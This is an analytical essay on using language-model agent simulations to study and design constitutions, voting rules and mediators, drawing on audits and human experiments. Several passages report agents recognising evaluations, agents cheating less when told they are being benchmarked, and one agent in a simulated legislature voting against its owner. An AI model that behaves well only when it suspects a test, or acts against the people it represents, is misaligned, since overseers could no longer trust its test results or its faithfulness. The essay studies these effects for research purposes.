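By this test, a constitution that exists only in the prompt also counts as steering. A simulated parliament can run without principles in its prompts, and removing them would probably also remove any good behaviour they produce. But the audit makes an exception for whatever the researcher set out to study. An experiment on how selfish people share a resource may make its agents selfish, and one on charters may give its agents a charter.

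A researcher who relies on this exception can't also claim that good behaviour under the charter emerged from the society. This matters most when the index penalises much of what the charter forbids, as in *Democracy-in-Silico*.

Enforced rules cause less trouble because a prompt can state them as facts. It can tell an agent that expelling a member takes four votes without hinting at how to vote. The surrounding text can still steer agents, however. AgentElect's prompt asked candidates for their principles of sustainable fishing, which reveals what a good leader should want. Asking only for "your plans as leader" would show whether candidates thought of conservation themselves.

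### Friends, enemies and a famous theory

Another repeated experiment tested whether agents recognised the experiment. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that relationships among three people tend towards balance. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. Cisneros-Velarde asked in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (2024) whether language models behave this way.

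Each of three agents has a positive or negative opinion of each of the other two, which makes six opinions and 64 possible starting patterns. The auditors ran each pattern ten times with Llama 3 70B, for ten rounds per run. In the original design, the prompt tells an agent its opinions of the other two and what one of them thinks of the other, then asks whether its new opinion will be positive or negative. All six of the audit's newer models recognised Heider's theory behind this prompt. In the simulation, agents frequently named the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of groups ended up balanced.

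The auditors then redesigned the experiment to hide the theory. They gave the agents names and personalities and had them talk to one another. Each agent had to work out from the conversation who liked whom. The agents described their opinions in their own words, and a program classified each description as positive or negative. Only 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced. An agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the tension but stayed friends with both.

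The difference is far too large to be chance, but recognition may not explain all of it, because hiding the theory also meant hiding the relationships. Someone who doesn't know that her two friends dislike each other has no reason to choose between them, whether or not she has heard of Heider. A cleaner test would show the relationships but describe them in a way that doesn't resemble the theory.

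The auditors also introduced the changes in steps. Conversation alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and then hiding the theory brought the total drop to 26 points, if the published figures are cumulative, as the totals suggest. Personalities would then account for about half of the drop, but the auditors attribute all of it to the agents' awareness of the theory.

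Balance also did not vanish in the redesigned experiment, although the auditors write that it did. Only 5 of the 64 starting patterns, or about 8%, are balanced by the strict definition, so the groups still became much more balanced than they were at the start.

In a third case, the main finding held. In De Marzo and co-workers' artificial network, a few agents had most of the connections. The network kept this general shape when agents chose their contacts after talking to them, even without the reshuffled names that the original study had relied on.

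The auditors chose five experiments that had published complete code and broke either the minimal-control or the unawareness criterion, so the sample is not random. The results show that such faults can change a conclusion, but not how many of the other studies would reach a different conclusion if repeated.

### Better models recognise more

Before the main audit, the auditors reviewed 39 papers with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4. Those models identified the experiment in 50.8% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the newer ones. The figures come from different sets of studies, so part of the increase may be due to the studies rather than the models. Running both generations of models on the same prompts would show how much is due to the models.

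Agents are likely to recognise experiments more often as models improve, even though many other faults of simulated people, such as forgetting what they said earlier, should become less common. A newer model has probably been trained on more published experiments, including earlier simulations with language models, and it can infer a prompt's purpose from fewer clues. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

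One remedy the auditors suggest is to use models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model whose training text ends in 1930. That text could not include an experiment from 2006, but it would also contain nothing about modern parties or public services, so such a model would suit abstract games better than simulated elections. An easier option is to change the story and the payoffs so that the published answer is no longer correct. If agents still give that answer, they are probably repeating it from their training data.

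### Testing the audit

The audit uses language models as judges, and they are not very reliable. The auditors compared the models' verdicts on steering with those of humans for 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The six models averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61 for Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3.

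The models also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the instructions for steering, and even Gemini, the most lenient judge, flagged 27%. The auditors found that models often mistook personality descriptions for steering, while human judges considered them necessary for a varied population. The average of 50.6%, a rough estimate, may therefore be too high.

The recognition test has a different weakness, a leading question. The model is told to identify an experiment, told that the experiment may replicate an earlier one, and asked which social phenomenon the user is studying "on you". A person might answer this correctly without having suspected anything beforehand. The 65.2% measures how often current models can identify an experiment when prompted to, and agents may do so less often during a simulation. The figure is an especially poor guide to older studies, whose agents ran on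 weaker models. The agents that named Heider's theory while forming their opinions are better evidence, because nobody had asked them about it.

The auditors say their principles don't apply to studies that ask only how a group of machines behaves. But their published screening criteria don't cover whether a study makes any claim about people, and their examples of open-ended societies include Moltbook, a network of AI agents. A study of such a network could fail the realism test for lacking human data it didn't need. Some of the 91.1% may be failures of this kind.

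A company testing a constitution for its own agents can therefore ignore realism. It can also ignore minimal control, since it should test the exact instructions its agents will have at work, however much those instructions steer them. Unawareness still matters, because agents that behave well only when they suspect a test will behave differently in use.

Some early evidence suggests that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave single agents a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work "very tentative". If groups respond in the same way, a council of agents could break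 its charter in real use despite following it in every test. The company could check for this by adding a similar line to half of its test runs and comparing the results.

### Is validation the central difficulty?

The audit's findings bear on an older argument about how to validate simulations with language models, meaning how to check them against the real world. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers do this in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* They find that researchers have not dealt adequately with validation, a long-standing weakness of agent-based models, and argue that black-box language models may make this weakness worse by making simulations harder to interpret, standardise and replicate. The review was published in 2026 as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

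*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends these simulations, which it defines as the use of language modelling to produce "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can treat like data from human subjects. Its argument covers how such simulations could be developed, and it discusses separately whether they should be.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Under Anthis and colleagues' definition, a simulation that nobody can verify does not yet count as the kind they defend. Larooij and Törnberg describe what researchers have done so far, and the audit mostly supports them, since only about a third of the studies it could classify compared their results with human data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still describes validation methods as "nascent". But human results already exist for many public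 goods games, and most of the studies in that category could have used some for comparison.

The main disagreement is over how much researchers can verify, which depends on what they simulate. The case for the method is strongest when agents stand in for individual research subjects. Park and colleagues could compare each agent with the person it copied, and the model could not have memorised those people's private answers. Validation is much harder for a whole society under an untried constitution because, as with a runoff in South Korea, there is no human result to compare with the simulation.

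Human results exist for laboratory experiments on voting and punishment, but a model may have read those results. Researchers could avoid this by designing a new experiment, publishing the agents' predictions, and only then running it with people.

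## From a simulated result to a real constitution

Suppose a simulation passes every check so far. Its agents don't recognise the experiment, the prompts don't steer them, and over many runs with several models a mediator makes a simulated council less hostile. A town council with a history of shouting matches might take this as a reason to appoint a mediator. So might a company whose AI agents quarrel over a shared computing budget. Either way, the argument from the simulation to the decision needs five premises:

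1. The mediator caused the drop in conflict in the simulation.
2. It did so through a particular mechanism.
3. That mechanism also operates in the real setting.
4. Nothing in the real setting cancels its effect.
5. The outcome that the simulation measured is the one that matters.

### A mediator for the town council

Repeated runs with and without the mediator can establish that it caused the drop. The mechanism is harder to identify, because the mediator may work by proposing compromises or merely by filling the debate with polite text. Adding a condition in which the mediator is equally polite but proposes nothing would help distinguish the two.

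Even if the compromises turn out to explain the simulated result, they might not work on councillors. The best evidence on whether they would comes from an experiment with people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They call it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach agreement through discussion.

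Participants in small groups, typically of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the program counted these predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a set of revised statements.

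Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so this doesn't show that the machine beats professionals. The evidence on conflict is more relevant to the council. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. After mediation, the gap widened by about eight points on average, as if four people in a hundred had switched to the larger side. The gap didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

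Several things in a council chamber could cancel this effect. The participants never spoke to one another and had nothing to lose by giving way, whereas councillors have parties, voters and old grudges. A councillor who expects the mediator to look for middle ground also has a reason to exaggerate her position. Mediation produced no consistent shift on Brexit, where many people's views were already fixed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that mediation without direct contact does little to build trust or empathy, and that nobody knows whether a proposal can last without them.

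Agreement may also be the wrong outcome to measure. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs can end up agreeing on them. The mediator in *Democracy-in-Silico* likewise won a majority for a self-contradictory budget. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not make consensus its goal. Calming the councillors wouldn't help the town if they are shouting because one of them has noticed a corrupt contract.

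The council could therefore have a fairly good case for trying a mediator. The idea would have come from the simulation, but nearly all the evidence for it would come from the human experiment.

### A mediator for the company's agents

The company can rely much more on the simulation, because it can test its own agents. As long as nothing changes, it may not even need to know why the mediator works. Once it replaces a model or adds a new kind of agent, it needs to know why in order to guess whether the mediator will still work.

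The condition that nothing changes applies to more than the models. Chupilkin argues that researchers should report a simulation's result together with its rules for matching, sequencing, information, aggregation, and opportunities to revise a choice or leave. If the company tests agents that speak in turn and then deploys agents that all act at once, it has changed the institution. The mediator's effect could also disappear if some agents work for a supplier whose instructions conflict with the company's, or if the agents behaved better in the simulation because they suspected a test.

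The company also has to ask whether it wants less conflict, because an agent that holds out may be the only one that noticed a mistake. A better measure would be how much useful work the agents complete with the budget and how many errors the mediator's compromises let through.

### What each use requires

Few uses of a simulation need all five premises. This ranking runs from the least demanding use to the most demanding.

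| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Finding loopholes in a draft rule | One run in which an agent exploits the rule, and a person who confirms that the wording allows it |
| Generating hypotheses | A mechanism plausible enough to be worth testing |
| Choosing which rules to test on people | Evidence that agents rank similar rules as people do |
| Predicting effects | Evidence that agents match the size of people's responses, including to rules that are new to them |
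| Justifying adoption | All five premises, plus the consent of those who will live under the rule |

Loopholes come first because a person can check them without trusting the simulation. If an agent gets round the village's two-thirds rule by relabelling its motion, a lawyer can confirm from the charter that this works, whether or not people behave like the agent. But a simulation that finds no loophole is poor evidence that none exists, since a human politician may try things the agents didn't. Hypotheses also carry little risk, because a false one wastes only the effort of testing it.

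The best evidence for choosing which rules to test on people comes from auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with published results from human experiments. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. Under a first-price rule, she pays her own bid, so she should bid less than the item is worth to her. Under a second-price rule, she pays the next-highest bid, so she should bid what the item is worth to her. The table gives the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

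| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed from published summaries) | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction, as people do. The direction of their errors matched people's much less reliably. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little. GPT-5 mini bid almost perfectly in both auctions, so its results can't show which auction confuses people.

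GPT-4o's difficulty ranking of five auction formats matched the human ranking on eight of the ten pairs. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking several models against known human rankings, using those models to screen designs, and then testing the remaining designs on people. The GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

They leave open whether this works for voting. One reason for caution is that a researcher who screened rules with Teo's Qwen models would have discarded punishment, even though it worked for people.

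### A rule drafted on simulated players

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest example of designing a rule in simulation and then testing it on people. In the study's game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player always receives ten coins, and the other three all receive the same number, between two and ten. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. The researchers wanted a rule that players would vote for.

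They compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player gives 5 of her 10 coins, two poor players each give 1 of their 2, and the third poor player gives nothing. The 7 coins grow to 11.2, which the standard rules divide as follows. The last column shows how the AI's rule did against each one in the experiment.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor contributor gets | Free-rider gets | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
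|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 54.5% |

To design the AI's rule, the researchers recorded games played by about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to contribute and vote as those people had. These virtual players learned about people only from this game and were not language models playing characters. Another program then tested redistribution rules on the virtual players and adjusted the rules to win more votes.

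Finally, new participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for one of them. Each rule's chance of governing the last paid rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. The AI's rule resembled the third rule in the table, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rule was small, and when the poor players had only two coins each, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the votes, statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

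The researchers also tested how much the realism of the virtual players mattered by repeating the design process with players that learned only to maximise their own earnings. The resulting rule paid the poor majority generously but gave little to the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. In a direct vote, 57.2% of participants preferred the rule designed with human-like players. The two rules did equally well when everyone started with ten coins, so errors in simulating human behaviour may show up only under some conditions.

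This design avoids most of the five-premise argument because real people made the final choice. The researchers counted human votes, so they didn't have to assume that virtual votes predicted them. Applying the result to a country's taxes would still mean generalizing from a half-hour game, which the experiment doesn't support. Koster and colleagues say explicitly that their results are no argument for "AI government".

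*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, a follow-up by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), applied the method to a commons. A manager hands out resources from a pool of up to 200 units, and whatever the four players return grows by 40%. If the manager always divides the pool equally, players keep too much and the pool usually collapses. If it divides the pool in proportion to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing from then on. An AI manager trained to maximise players' total earnings learned to cut off players who returned nothing for a few rounds, then readmit them with a generous offer.

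The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, with

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. With a full pool everyone gets the same, but at 180 units only about 10% of the pool goes out in equal shares. The virtual players had never seen this rule, yet they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the AI manager with real people. Simulated players can therefore predict the effects of a new rule, at least when they have learned from many people playing the same game. No such data exist for an untried constitution.

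In a later round of the experiment, a retrained AI manager produced higher total earnings than the simple rule. Players still preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The AI had maximised the outcome the researchers chose, but the players also cared about other things.

### Agents that act for real people

Human attention limits how widely any of these methods can be used. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people who use an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, then mediating between the groups' statements. *Habermolt* goes further and delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. Anyone arguing from simulation to reality must then also ask whether each agent acts as its owner would.

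Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a test in a Stanford class of thirty students. Each student voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing what the votes were for. A week later, the students taught their own agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, how they thought about such questions. The agents matched 62% of their owners' votes on average, and two matched all ten. One of those two owners had asked his agent for the hardest questions it could think of, and the other had told his to argue with him.

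An average of 62% is too low for a legislature. Suppose thirty people split 18 to 12 on a proposal, and each agent independently has a 62% chance of voting as its owner would. The agents' expected vote is then 15.7 to 14.3, and their majority matches their owners' only a little more than half the time.

The class then put the agents in a legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the program enforced every deal, even if an agent later wanted to back out. Students could watch but not intervene. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way. One voted against its owner on every proposal without explaining why. Another sold its vote on the issue its owner cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, though Free Systems warns that this could have been a fluke. The tokens were worth nothing outside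 the game, and the class ran the legislature only once, so the exercise is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would.

Free Systems also mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude agents divided a budget and wrote their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents eventually spent nearly all their time on procedure.

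A larger trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in northern California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the trial involved 239 agents, which recommended events, arranged introductions and negotiated with one another. One resident built a public forum for the agents, where they wrote 469 posts and "worked on a living constitution". Cosmos Institute reports no vote to adopt the text and no way of enforcing it. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the agents drafted it spontaneously, though they relied on the forum the resident had built.

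According to Huxiu, two agents with different names replied to the same forum proposal from a single account. That account could have counted twice in a vote, a problem that any charter for agents would also need to address.

Some of the community's agents did make a binding decision. Residents created 82 "Sims", agents with written values and a speaking style, to divide $10,000 among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each proposal, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to projects including a sauna, 3D-printer filament and a study of trauma imaging. One owner said their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another corrected a Sim's vote. But the owners never approved the final allocation, and Cosmos Institute concludes that a more consequential system would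 need that approval and ways to correct or withdraw an agent's decision.

The agents also used up the community's shared supply of computing credits, although each was only trying to help its owner. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this.

Before the event, the organisers published a prediction that agents would broaden participation in community decisions more than they deepened it (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). The counts in the later account don't show whether this happened because they include no comparison with similar decisions made without agents. Cosmos Institute wants the next trial to compare decisions led by people, decisions led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two.

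### Consent and the making of citizens

Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not serve every purpose of politics. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes between collecting citizens' preferences and forming citizens. In ancient Athens, a few administrators could have made decisions faster than the assembly, but citizens learned to govern by taking part. Alexis de Tocqueville defended juries on similar grounds in the nineteenth century. He thought that judges were quicker and made fewer legal errors, but that jury service taught people to take responsibility. On this view, if a town adopts a simulated charter, its residents miss what they would have learned by working it out together, even if they would have written the same text.

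Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, raise a related objection about authority. They argue that people need fair and transparent procedures for settling disputes because their interests conflict and their power is unequal, and that predicting what people would decide cannot replace those procedures. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

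One reply is that a simulation need only inform the people who decide. Koster and colleagues close their paper on the 2024 commons experiment with the hope that machine learning will help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers". This reply works well when simulations are used to find loopholes, because residents still draft, debate and vote on the charter, but with more knowledge of its weaknesses.

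A referendum works less well when the simulation chooses the options. If a town simulates 200 charters and holds a referendum on the best two, residents vote freely, but whoever chose the measure of "best" has already rejected the other 198. Participants in the Democratic AI experiment could likewise choose between two rules but not propose a third. The town could reduce the power of whoever chooses the measure by publishing it along with the rejected charters, and by letting residents amend the finalists or add their own.

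Consent can also affect how well a rule works. People in an experiment by Dal Bó and his co-authors cooperated more under a rule they had chosen, so a town that adopts a charter because it did well in a simulation, rather than because residents chose it, may get less cooperation than the simulation predicted.

The argument about forming citizens applies to people who let agents take part in politics for them. An owner whose Sim evaluates 35 proposals doesn't have to read any of them. Requiring her approval would give her back control of the decision, but she could still approve it without reading the proposals. The argument hardly applies to a company's agents, which have no civic life to learn.
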